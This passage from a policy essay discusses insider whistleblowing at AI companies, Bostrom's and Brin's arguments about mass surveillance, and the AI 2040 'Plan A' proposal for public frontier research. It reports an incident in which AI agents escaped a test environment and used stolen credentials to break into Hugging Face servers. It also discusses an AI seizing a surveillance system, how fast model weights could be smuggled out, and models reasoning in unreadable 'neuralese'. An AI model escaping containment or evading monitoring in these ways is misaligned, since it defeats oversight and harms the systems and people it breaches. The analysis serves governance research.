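California's SB 53 addressed part of that complaint. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. These employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in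 Congress, would protect employees and contractors nationwide, including when they report to a member of Congress.

Like Rotblat's scheme, these laws designate an official recipient for reports and protect people who report from punishment. However, they create no duty to report, only a right, and the recipient is a national or state authority, so they would do little to expose a project that the government wanted to hide.

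OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how uncertain an insider's position can still be. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, along with Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

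The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not describe the violations more specifically. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also responded in an internal memo.

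Korbak said his managers told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three write that they had followed the working norms of the time. They argue that everyone at the company "is left guessing where the line is" if people can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier.

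Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. A company does need to control what its staff send out, since a careless email to an evaluator could reveal algorithmic secrets or help an attacker. But SB 53 might not protect the three even if their account is entirely accurate, because they were not the kind of whistleblowers it was written to cover. They say they were doing assigned work with an outside organisation, and outside evaluators are not among the recipients the law lists.

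The dismissals could also discourage people who have nothing to do with the dispute. An employee who is thinking about reporting a danger will notice that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, and may decide against reporting before learning why they were dismissed. METR's inspections also depend on such employees, because they answer its questions.

### How many insiders it takes

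A small change in people's willingness to speak can greatly change the chance that a violation is reported, especially when many people know about it. If 500 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it instead of no chance, the probability of at least one report rises from zero to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only 20 people know, it rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

We also assume that any report leads to discovery. In the earlier deterrence model, a 99% chance would then deter even the company with 1,000 to gain. An 18% chance would not deter the company with 10 to gain, because it is slightly below the 20% needed.

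The chance that someone reports a problem depends on how many people know about it, which may be far fewer than the number who work on the project. Melman observed that many American factory workers made parts without knowing what they were for. Similarly, a company with 500 researchers might tell only 20 of them what its newest model was doing. A fearful atmosphere also makes reports less likely. If a controversial dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report from 500 people would fall from 99% to 39%.

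The assumption of independence is doubtful, because colleagues share managers, lawyers and often beliefs. They may all own shares in the company, or all be convinced that a rival would behave worse. Suppose half of all companies have an open culture, in which each insider has a 2% chance of reporting, and nobody ever reports in the other half. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a report from 500 insiders at a company picked at random is now only 50%. Hiring more people would not raise that chance, because insiders in the second group would still never report. Melman cited real cases like this, including secret arms production in Weimar Germany and in Palestine, where the governments or organisers could draw on the strong convictions of much of the population.

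Apollo Research expects AI companies to automate research, which would reduce the number of insiders. If each of a company's 500 researchers independently had a 1% chance of reporting a problem, the chance of at least one report would be 99%. Replacing 480 of them with AI agents would lower that to 18%, and each of the remaining 20 would need about a 21% chance of reporting to restore it. Those 20 might well be less willing to report than their former colleagues, because a company would probably keep its most senior and trusted people, who have the most to lose.

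AI agents could in principle report violations themselves, but 500 copies of one model could not replace 500 human insiders. Training that makes one copy keep quiet affects all the others, and the company chooses the training. The company also decides whether the agents can contact anyone outside it. The agents' logs might still contain evidence of a violation, but the company would control who can read them.

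## Whether everyone would have to be watched

If one person could someday cause a catastrophe with an AI system built at home, inspectors would probably miss it, and so would whistleblowers, because someone who works alone has no colleagues to report them. Safety might then require monitoring every part of society, including private homes. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument of this kind. The paper is about technology in general, and AI appears in it mainly as a tool for watching people.

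### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not drawn one so far to luck. Balls can't be put back in the urn, because people can't un-invent a technology.

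Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. No government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. The threat of punishment would have stopped most people, but not the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

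The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
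- People and states have many different motives, and a few would choose destruction.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development is not certain to continue. Bostrom had allowed for the first point. He guesses that halving the number of such people would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because with some technologies a single malicious user might be enough. Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, still wants to reduce the number of malicious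 users, and also proposes mapping possible technologies to show in advance which ones are dangerous. A good map would let governments watch a few fields closely and leave the rest alone.

### A camera around every neck

To show what complete prevention might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors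 check the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. He thinks the technology may soon reach that price, which is not an estimate of its current cost. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

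Mistakes could be a bigger problem than money. Bostrom suggests that after easy nuclear weapons had ruined a few major cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the world had 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even to stay within that limit, the software and the officers together could wrongly pick out no more than one person in 10,000.

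Bostrom himself warns that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who thought everything they said was on the record might become "guarded and blandly conventional". But waiting to build the system is also risky, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He therefore considers building it early and leaving it mostly switched off, which he admits would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these risks. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the same forum, critic and commenter agree that he offers one reason for surveillance and not a final judgement.

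This reason also applies mainly to weapons anyone could make. Bostrom describes other dangers that watching individuals would do much less to prevent, such as states gaining a strong incentive to strike first, or millions of polluters each doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster. When he mentions AI as a threat, he groups it with the first-strike danger. In a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a rival who would take the risk. Watching everyone would not stop that race, because everybody would already know who was in it, but an enforceable agreement between the developers or their governments might.

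### Cameras that anyone can use

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks the important question about surveillance is who controls the cameras. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book, he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamppost and hardly any street crime. In one city, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can call up any camera on a wristwatch, including the ones in police headquarters and the camera control room. A police officer arresting a shoplifter there takes care to follow the rules because strangers may be watching.

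The second city has reciprocal transparency, which means people can watch those who watch them. Brin admits he would find it hard to get used to either city. But he thinks the cameras are coming whatever the law says, and that the rich, the powerful and the police will always have the best ones. He quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that privacy laws only "make the bugs smaller". On this view, ordinary people can't choose a world without surveillance, but they can demand access to what the cameras see.

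Brin also argues that being able to see others protects privacy. Diners in a restaurant rarely stare at one another, partly because they would be embarrassed to be caught. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a nosy customer could make a small hole and stare unseen.

Brin's open city would not stop Bostrom's bomb-makers, because homes there remain private. *The Transparent Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Brin's book, proposes giving up almost all privacy, including in the home, and outlawing obvious secret languages. If somebody discovered how to make a species-ending virus with common laboratory equipment, biotechnology workers could see which of their colleagues had read about the method, who seemed unusually moody, and who had gone to the laboratory at three in the morning. The essay suggests that this might save the species even if every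 government failed to recognise the threat.

That works only if somebody is looking at the right moment. One commenter replied that people already have more information than they can handle, and that a single plotter who escaped notice for a while would be enough. The author expects software to do much of the monitoring, but this weakens the case for reciprocity, because everyone might have access to the same recordings while only a few companies and governments had the AI and computing power to search them all. The author concedes that large companies might still analyse the data better than the public could.

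### When watching back gives little protection

In the 2008 essay *Privacy and Power*, security expert Schneier makes the standard objection to Brin. When a police officer demands your identification, they can look you up in databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives you no comparable power. Schneier concludes that it is generally good to force openness on governments but generally bad to force it on ordinary people.

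Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replied that secrecy helps the powerful even more, and that citizens can make up for their individual weakness by joining campaign groups. Brin also asked who would decide which people are powerful enough to need watching, since the powerful would probably write the definition. That is a fair question about society in general, but it is easier to answer for AI, because a company with 100,000 advanced chips is plainly not an ordinary citizen.

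Schneier's best example is the case of Erik Crespo, whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005, when he was 17. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury. The recording mattered because a court could act on it. Brin says that when American police arrest people for recording them, judges throw out the charges "every time". This is a sweeping claim, and it also relies on judges. A commenter on the LessWrong essay asked how much it helps to watch the police if they still have all the guns, and gave Hong Kong as an example. Where courts answer to the police, people who see film of a beating may learn only what will happen to them if they protest.

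Voting raises a different difficulty, because the secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted. If everyone could see every vote, a rich candidate could buy votes and check that the sellers had voted as agreed, and an employer could punish staff who voted the wrong way. The public could see the candidate's vote too, but that would not help the staff. The LessWrong essay's author raised this problem in the comments, after hearing an interview with the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and called it a "pretty stern criticism". It does seem to require an exception, because citizens need some secrecy to remove the people who govern them.

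Reciprocity may also fail to protect an unpopular minority. A commenter on Schneier's essay gave the example of a gay person or an atheist living among hostile neighbours. That person could see everything the neighbours did, but would find little that anyone wanted to punish. The LessWrong essay offers the hope that people would become more tolerant once they saw how strange everyone is, and that no orthodoxy could silence so many visible heretics. That might happen with habits that turn out to be common, but it is less likely to help a small group that the majority already knows about and dislikes. In the meantime, the majority could identify every member of the group.

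The essay treats war as an unsolved problem. It compares an open state fighting a closed one to a chess player who sees only some of the opponent's pieces while the opponent sees the whole board. An open society might be rich enough to win anyway, and the essay suggests using war games to test whether a tenfold advantage in wealth would be enough. An open state could also prove that it was not planning an attack, which would remove one reason for others to attack it.

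But nuclear deterrence depends partly on secrecy. Bostrom notes that missile submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War because neither side expected to find and destroy all of the other's in a first strike. A state that published its submarines' positions would give its enemy the incentive to strike first that Bostrom fears. A completely open state would therefore need another deterrent, or rivals that were equally open.

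### Stopping halfway

The first commenter on the LessWrong essay predicts that any attempt at total transparency would get "exactly halfway". Anyone could look into ordinary people's lives, while the powerful would keep their privacy by citing a respectable reason such as national security. The commenter compares this to police body cameras that stop working at the crucial moment, and expects the powerful to use their advantage against anyone who organised to take it away.

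The author replied that the essay does not propose stopping halfway, and that if an attempt failed partway through, society should undo all of it. The author might drop the idea if war games showed that states need secret services. Another participant pointed out that the halfway outcome is already arriving by default. If so, people who favour transparency should work on exposing officials and not help to expose anyone else.

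The promise to undo everything is the weakest part of the reply. The people with exemptions would by then control the cameras and could watch the campaign to remove them. A transition would also have to happen one system at a time, as a commenter on Schneier's essay observed, and each step could shift power before the next one restored the balance. The LessWrong essay adds to the problem by saying that if reciprocal transparency turned out to be a bad idea, people should still try to deploy constrained forms of the global surveillance that Bostrom describes. That may be the best choice if the alternative is extinction, but it would leave ordinary people in much the position the first commenter feared.

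The order of the steps toward transparency would therefore matter a lot, because a society that first opened its police, ministries and largest companies to scrutiny could stop there without having exposed anyone who lacked power.

### Brin's plan for AI

Brin has since applied reciprocal accountability to AI itself. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) rejects three familiar pictures of AI: a corporate slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, and a single all-powerful ruler. His Wired essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, proposes instead that each AI have a registered identity and a physical home for its core, so that others could hold it responsible for what it did. AIs of roughly equal strength would then compete and report one another's misconduct.

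In *AI and consciousness*, Brin (2025) expects advanced AI to think too fast and too obscurely for any human institution to catch its mistakes, so he does not leave this job to people. He thinks other AIs could keep up and do it if they were rewarded for exposing errors and dangerous plans. He compares this to hiring a lawyer to deal with somebody else's lawyer. His 2026 book, *AiLIEN MINDS*, makes a similar case.

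The comparison is weak because AIs, unlike lawyers, can be copied quickly and in large numbers. Anyone who obtained a model's weights could run it on unregistered machines, and the registered AIs could report that copy only if they came across evidence of it. Brin's plan also requires rivals of similar strength, so it would work badly if one developer moved far ahead, and it assumes that the AIs would not gain more by colluding. The plan could usefully add to human oversight of known systems, but people would still have to look for the chips that unknown systems run on.

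### How many places would need watching

Brin thinks that if AI is possible, only an absolute dictatorship with "total surveillance of the entire planet" could prevent it, because somebody might build it in a secret laboratory or a "basement hobby shop". Whether somebody could build it that way depends on the resources it requires. A developer who needs 100,000 advanced chips and as much electricity as a small city could not work in a basement.

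A dangerous technology is easier to control when few people can work on it. In 1975 the leading genetics laboratories agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA while they worked out safety rules. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from Brin's new book, calls this a success and attributes it to the small number of laboratories, all known and transparent. Brin thinks those conditions no longer hold, and that a forced pause on AI would drive talented people into secret laboratories. For now, though, a secret laboratory at the frontier would need a very large secret data centre. While that remains true, governments can concentrate on chip factories, big data centres and a few companies without watching everyone else.

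Falling costs could change this. The table shows what would happen if the cost of matching a $300 million model fell tenfold every two years and the number of chips needed fell at the same pace. Bernardi and colleagues' figures for GPT-3 imply this rate of decline in cost. The table also uses estimates of how visible data centres are, from Scher and Thiergart and from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Years from now | Cost of matching the model | H100 chips | Visibility of the site |
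|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | 100,000 | Draws about 130 megawatts |
| 2 | $30 million | 10,000 | Near the limit of what satellites reliably find |
| 4 | $3 million | 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a hotel's |
| 6 | $300,000 | 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container |

On these assumptions, inspectors would have two to four years before satellite detection became unreliable, and about six before the equipment fitted in someone's yard. If costs fell tenfold only every four years, inspectors would have twice as long. One early model is weak evidence for a trend. A patient developer could shorten the time available by using fewer chips for longer, and existing stocks of hidden chips would shorten it too.

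The table describes a model of fixed ability, but the best models will improve in the meantime. Six years from now, a model as good as today's best might be cheap but fairly harmless, if defenders had used much stronger models to repair software and prepare for disease outbreaks. Or it might still be able to help somebody kill millions of people. Nobody knows which abilities will stay dangerous after defences improve, and this matters as much as the model's price.

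The number of capable builders matters too. If 1,000 people could build a dangerous system, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to Bostrom's apocalyptic group, the chance that at least one belonged to it would be about 0.1%. With a million such people it would be about 63%, and with ten million it would be close to certain. But if only one person in a billion wanted a catastrophe, the chance would be only about 1% even with ten million builders. Bostrom's figure is a guess, so the critics who say that such people are rare may be right, in which case it might not be necessary to watch everyone.

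If somebody stole or published the weights of a dangerous model, an attacker could run it without paying to train one. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Protecting weights is therefore one of the best ways to avoid any need for mass surveillance.

Even cheap and dangerous AI would not always require watching everyone. A person who used AI to design a virus would still have to make it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines, and that employers could run background checks on people in certain laboratories. These measures would not involve watching most of the population, but they would not prevent an attack carried out entirely by software, which needs no special materials. The case for watching everyone is therefore strongest for an AI that is cheap to build or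 copy, can do enormous damage through ordinary computers, and remains ahead of the defences. If any of these conditions fails, narrower monitoring could provide most of the protection.

### Surveillance that keeps its owners in power

Brin's main objection to total surveillance is that it could bring about the disaster it was meant to prevent. Nobody could watch the whole planet without AI, so the state would have to give AI access to everything. A human dictator could then use the system to rule permanently, or an AI that escaped human control could take it over. He calls the final steps "trivial", which seems overstated, since an AI would not have to build the cameras but would still have to defeat whatever safeguards the system had.

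A human tyrant is perhaps the more immediate worry. Past dictators needed large numbers of police and informants, who could refuse orders, take bribes or change sides. Software that monitors everyone makes a ruler much less dependent on such people. In a note to his paper, Bostrom imagines a ruler who no longer needs human workers and has an AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance. Such a ruler could see a rebellion forming and stop it before most people knew it existed.

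Bostrom answers that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might still reduce the risk of tyranny if it kept a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. This argument is more persuasive for a sudden discovery in biology than for AI training, because the cost of training falls over years, and governments could measure the decline and prepare narrower controls in that time. Surveillance could also undermine the safeguard of independent consent, because the independent parties would wear the tags too, and a government could use what it learned about them to pressure them into agreeing.

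## Opening frontier AI research to the public

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. It proposes opening the largest AI data centres, not private homes, to public scrutiny. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the deal Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's second principle, after buying time, is "total research transparency".

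Under total research transparency, nearly all frontier AI research would be public as it happened, including code, experiments and training runs. Model weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information would stay secret. The team argues mainly that companies and governments would make better decisions if outsiders could check their reasoning. It also thinks both would find it harder to abuse their power.

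### Four degrees of openness

Larsen and his colleagues set three conditions for any arrangement. Each government must be able to verify how the other is using its compute without trusting it. The weights must be safe from the best state hackers. The public must still be able to use frontier models, because they think people learn far more from using a model than from reading its test results. Their supplement on transparency describes four options.

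Total research transparency is the most open option. Under filtered transparency, researchers, their computers, and American and Chinese auditors are inside a guarded boundary. Reports can leave once both governments have approved them, possibly with redactions. Model weights also leave, to be sent to the data centres that serve customers, and researchers leave when they go home.

Algorithmic security closes those gaps by requiring researchers and auditors to live on site and send nothing out, since even an ordinary report might contain encoded weights. Everyone else has to trust the auditors. Finally, a shutdown bans research that needs large amounts of compute. Governments enforce it by declaring their chips and inspecting each other's buildings, without having to see each other's algorithms.

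| Option | What the public sees | Who sees more | What stays secret | Estimated leak of new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | Nobody reads the secret part directly | Weights, much of the training data, some settings | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports and the finished models | Researchers and auditors on site | Whatever the two governments redact | 47% |
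| Algorithmic security | The finished models | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave | Almost everything about how the models work | 14% |
| Shutdown | That large-scale research has stopped | Inspectors who count chips | Existing algorithms | None, because research stops |

The team estimates what percentage of algorithmic progress would leak out under different levels of transparency. It calls these figures very rough guesses and would like security experts to make better ones. The estimate for total research transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of large datasets, which would stay inside. The estimate for filtered transparency is as high as 47% because a researcher can memorise a good idea and leave with it.

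Suppose that better methods make training 1,000 times more efficient over several years. Suppose also that the percentages apply to orders of magnitude, so that a 67% leak is worth a gain of 1,000^0.67. A covert project, one hidden from the people entitled to monitor it, could then do about 100 times as much with its chips under total research transparency, 26 times as much under filtered transparency, and 2.6 times as much under algorithmic security.

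That comparison assumes that research advances equally fast under each option. The team expects publication to slow it down, because a company benefits less from a discovery that its rivals can read about. If publication limited the gain to about 130-fold instead of 1,000-fold, the covert project would get no more than under filtered transparency. The result of the comparison therefore depends largely on whether publication would discourage research that much.

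### How the public would look in

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan requires the two governments to move almost all advanced chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Some would be inference data centres, which run finished models for customers. Anyone could send any request, but only verified output from an approved model could come out.

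The others would be research and development (R&D) data centres, where companies train models and run experiments. These are more dangerous, because AI systems could use them to improve AI faster than people could follow. Technology companies would still own and run them, side by side on shared campuses. American and Chinese monitoring devices would make sure that each company logged what it did, and the logs would go into databases with different rules:

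1. The opaque internal database holds the weights, the numbers a model computes while it works, some datasets and some training settings. Nobody can read it directly, including the company's own staff.
2. The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI models. Only people inside the security boundary can browse it.
3. The transparent public database records everything that enters or leaves the R&D data centre, and anyone can read it for free.

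Suppose a university researcher suspects that a new training method teaches a model to deceive its users. She could buy compute inside the R&D data centre and have the same access as the company's own researchers. She would never see the weights, but she could track the model's errors during training, run experiments on a half-trained version, or have an AI search the internal database and write her a report. Her results would go into the public database as they left the data centre.

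To prevent the model weights from leaking, the plan caps the total flow of data to the public database at about one megabyte per second. People who want information bid for a share of that capacity in a continuous auction.

A limit of one megabyte per second allows about 86 gigabytes a day, or 32 terabytes a year. A training program with a million lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, could be copied out in 40 seconds, so the limit does almost nothing to protect algorithms, and the team doesn't intend it to. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and would take 23 days to copy out using the whole channel. A thief who could use only 1% of the channel unnoticed would need more than six years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

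The limit therefore gives defenders time to notice a theft, but it cannot guarantee secrecy. In a year the channel could carry nearly sixteen copies of that model. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse copy could store each parameter in half a byte and cut the 23 days to six. Defenders can search the public record for anything odd, but an accomplice could also download the disguised weights from it. Larger models would be safer because they would take longer to copy.

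The limit would restrict honest readers too. If an AI agent writes 400 bytes of text per second, the channel can carry the output of 2,500 agents. A company with a million agents could release only 0.25 per cent of their text, or perhaps a few times more with compression. The public would depend heavily on summaries by AI models inside the data centre, and would have to trust those models.

Everybody can read whatever one person buys at the auction, so each reader has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. A company with something to hide could also outbid its critics and fill the channel with trivia. Reserving some capacity for courts, universities and journalists would help with both problems.

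### Better rules, if the evidence exists

The team's strongest argument is that public evidence would help officials decide which kinds of research to ban. At present, the only experts who know the latest facts work for the companies those officials regulate. If officials showed the evidence to rival companies, those companies would readily point out a competitor's recklessness, but they all share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, anyone could write a risk analysis, and officials and judges could compare many of them.

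Ajeya Cotra's experience of METR's inspection supports this, because every question had to be justified in advance. She adds on Planned Obsolescence that publication would make rules easier to write as well as to enforce. A regulator could adopt a fairly vague principle without spelling out every exception, because researchers at competing companies would notice violations of its spirit and point them out immediately.

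*AI 2040* describes a scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning while it works. The technique could be worth a fortune, but it would undermine safety testing before release. Because the result is published, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice it and debate it publicly. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president and Xi Jinping shout at each other on the phone until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

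In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn finds this ending inadequate. 1a3orn welcomes broad public knowledge of how companies train AI but doubts this way of providing it, arguing that publication only reveals the dangerous method, after which the stronger side gets its way. International agreements normally limit such bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure is supposed to do. 1a3orn doubts that the United States and China would agree on any procedure, since each would reject one that let the other win.

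A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt something better. They thought that even without it, research transparency and the threat of retaliation would improve on the present situation. 1a3orn answered that governments would hesitate to sign a deal with so little structure, because the evidence of dangerous AI might be a panel of experts who disagree, whereas everyone knows what a missile launch looks like on radar.

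1a3orn is right that Plan A has a gap, since two governments with the same evidence may still weigh profit and danger differently. This is a weaker objection to publication, because the governments would have at least as much trouble agreeing if each had only its own secret reports.

Publishing research could also leave officials with less evidence. The team concedes that this might encourage "safety theater", in which companies avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of how often their models misbehave. Under total research transparency, a cautious manager might never approve such a test because a bad result could be in the newspapers the next day. The result would reach only auditors and perhaps some other companies under filtered transparency.

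The design partly addresses this problem, because outsiders could pay to run the embarrassing tests themselves. That would work for tests anyone can think of, but it would not reveal the doubts that a company's engineers had stopped writing down, and those engineers often know best where to look for problems.

### More safety researchers and more readers

Most people who could do alignment research, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, have no access to the latest models. They work at universities, at nonprofits or at companies that have fallen behind. Under Plan A they could experiment on the newest models and build on everyone else's results, which should speed up the research.

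The team accepts that the main drawback is that covert projects could read those results too and would publish nothing in return. It thinks algorithms are so hard to keep from a determined state that discovering fewer of them is the better defence. Regulators would steer companies towards progress from larger training runs. Where companies did improve their methods, regulators would favour improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software built for particular chips.

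A covert project might be able to use an existing open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement pointed out that newly published techniques could make such models dangerous. Securing the weights of new models would not prevent this. The risk depends on how much a new technique can add to an old model's capabilities, which regulators might not learn until after publication.

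Tom Davidson sees another danger in published methods. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he notes that companies would have to publish new algorithms before the governments decided which were too dangerous to use, so banned techniques would gradually accumulate in public. A state that broke the deal could use them all almost at once, on far more chips than exist today. By his reading of the project's figures, there would be enough extra compute by 2033 to make an AI-driven burst of research 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year might take a couple of weeks.

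Davidson also worries that China, which now trails the United States in algorithms, would catch up by reading the published research. If the deal then collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race, which he fears could end in a single global dictatorship. He is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage.

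He leans towards doing the reverse of Plan A, at least at first, by freezing the supply of chips and letting methods improve slowly. He recognises that methods leak more easily than chips, so he wants better security, and methods that work only on a very large scale or on hardware that a covert project would not have. Filtered transparency would suit his approach better than total research transparency, which would let the public read about the methods that were making AI more capable.

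One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and restrict publication by law, citing America's long-standing limits on publishing military radar research. Only researchers with security clearance could learn about advanced methods, and the United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories. The commenter argued that AI had advanced because researchers gave their ideas away. Google, for instance, published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success.

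A member of the team answered that such restrictions would probably make the public worse at judging AI's risks, but was open to them if there were political will and a way to limit the harm. Another participant objected that if researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know about it and each could use it without the other noticing. This kind of secrecy keeps dangerous methods from small groups but not from the two governments, which are the parties best able to cheat.

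### Weaker reasons to race

AI companies compete partly through secret methods, and the team argues that publishing these methods would remove much of the reason to race for them. Its example is "neuralese", the reasoning in internal signals that METR asked companies about. Many researchers would be sorry to lose models that think in readable language, but each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a rival does so first. Under total research transparency, a company could see that no rival was seriously trying to develop it. The company would also know that making neuralese work would mean giving up readable reasoning for an advantage it had to share immediately.

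If government auditors were the only outsiders who could see the research, the old incentive would return. A company that had invested in neuralese would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that it was safer than it sounded.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that compulsory disclosure would weaken the incentive to discover new algorithms. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project quotes his objection and calls this effect "a feature, not a bug". It argues that the deal should limit how many algorithms people discover, because nobody can make the world forget them. The project also accepts that Plan A would cut AI companies' profits dramatically in the short run.

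Both sides therefore agree that publication would discourage invention, but they disagree about whether that is good. Krier doubts that AI will transform the economy nearly as fast as the team expects, and if he is right, the world would lose useful inventions for little gain in safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Vitalik Buterin, who says he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology. Buterin would be closer to the team if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, but he doesn't know which is true.

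It is also uncertain how much publication would discourage anyone. The reader who raised the problem of open-weight models thinks the team has overlooked first-mover advantage. A competitor can copy a program in less than a minute, but it still has to notice the program, understand it and spend weeks or months training a model with it. That delay could matter a great deal in a fast race, though less if the deal had already slowed everyone down.

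The history of the transformer suggests that publication may even speed up research, since people build on one another's ideas. The team relies on the two governments to limit the pace directly and regards the change in incentives as a second safeguard. If the governments failed to limit the pace, publication might make the race faster. Krier adds that algorithms have become less important relative to compute. If so, companies would lose less by publishing, but they could still race by buying more chips.

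### Hidden loyalties and concentrated power

A company could secretly train a model to favour its owners, and a government could order a company to do the same. The harm might be enormous if armies and ministries came to depend on the model. The team thinks that total research transparency "basically kills this threat", because American and Chinese monitors would record every step of training and the public could inspect the records.

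Krier thinks it is misleading to call the plan open when it would ban releasing weights. The project replied that outsiders can learn more from training code and data than from weights, which nobody can yet read properly. It also considers releasing weights riskier, because removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less compute than training a dangerous model from published code.

Some readers of the response to Krier disagreed. One would rather have the weights, because researchers have more techniques for examining them and faults in the data can be very hard to find. Another pointed out that companies increasingly train models by trial and error, so the code and data may reveal little about what the model learned.

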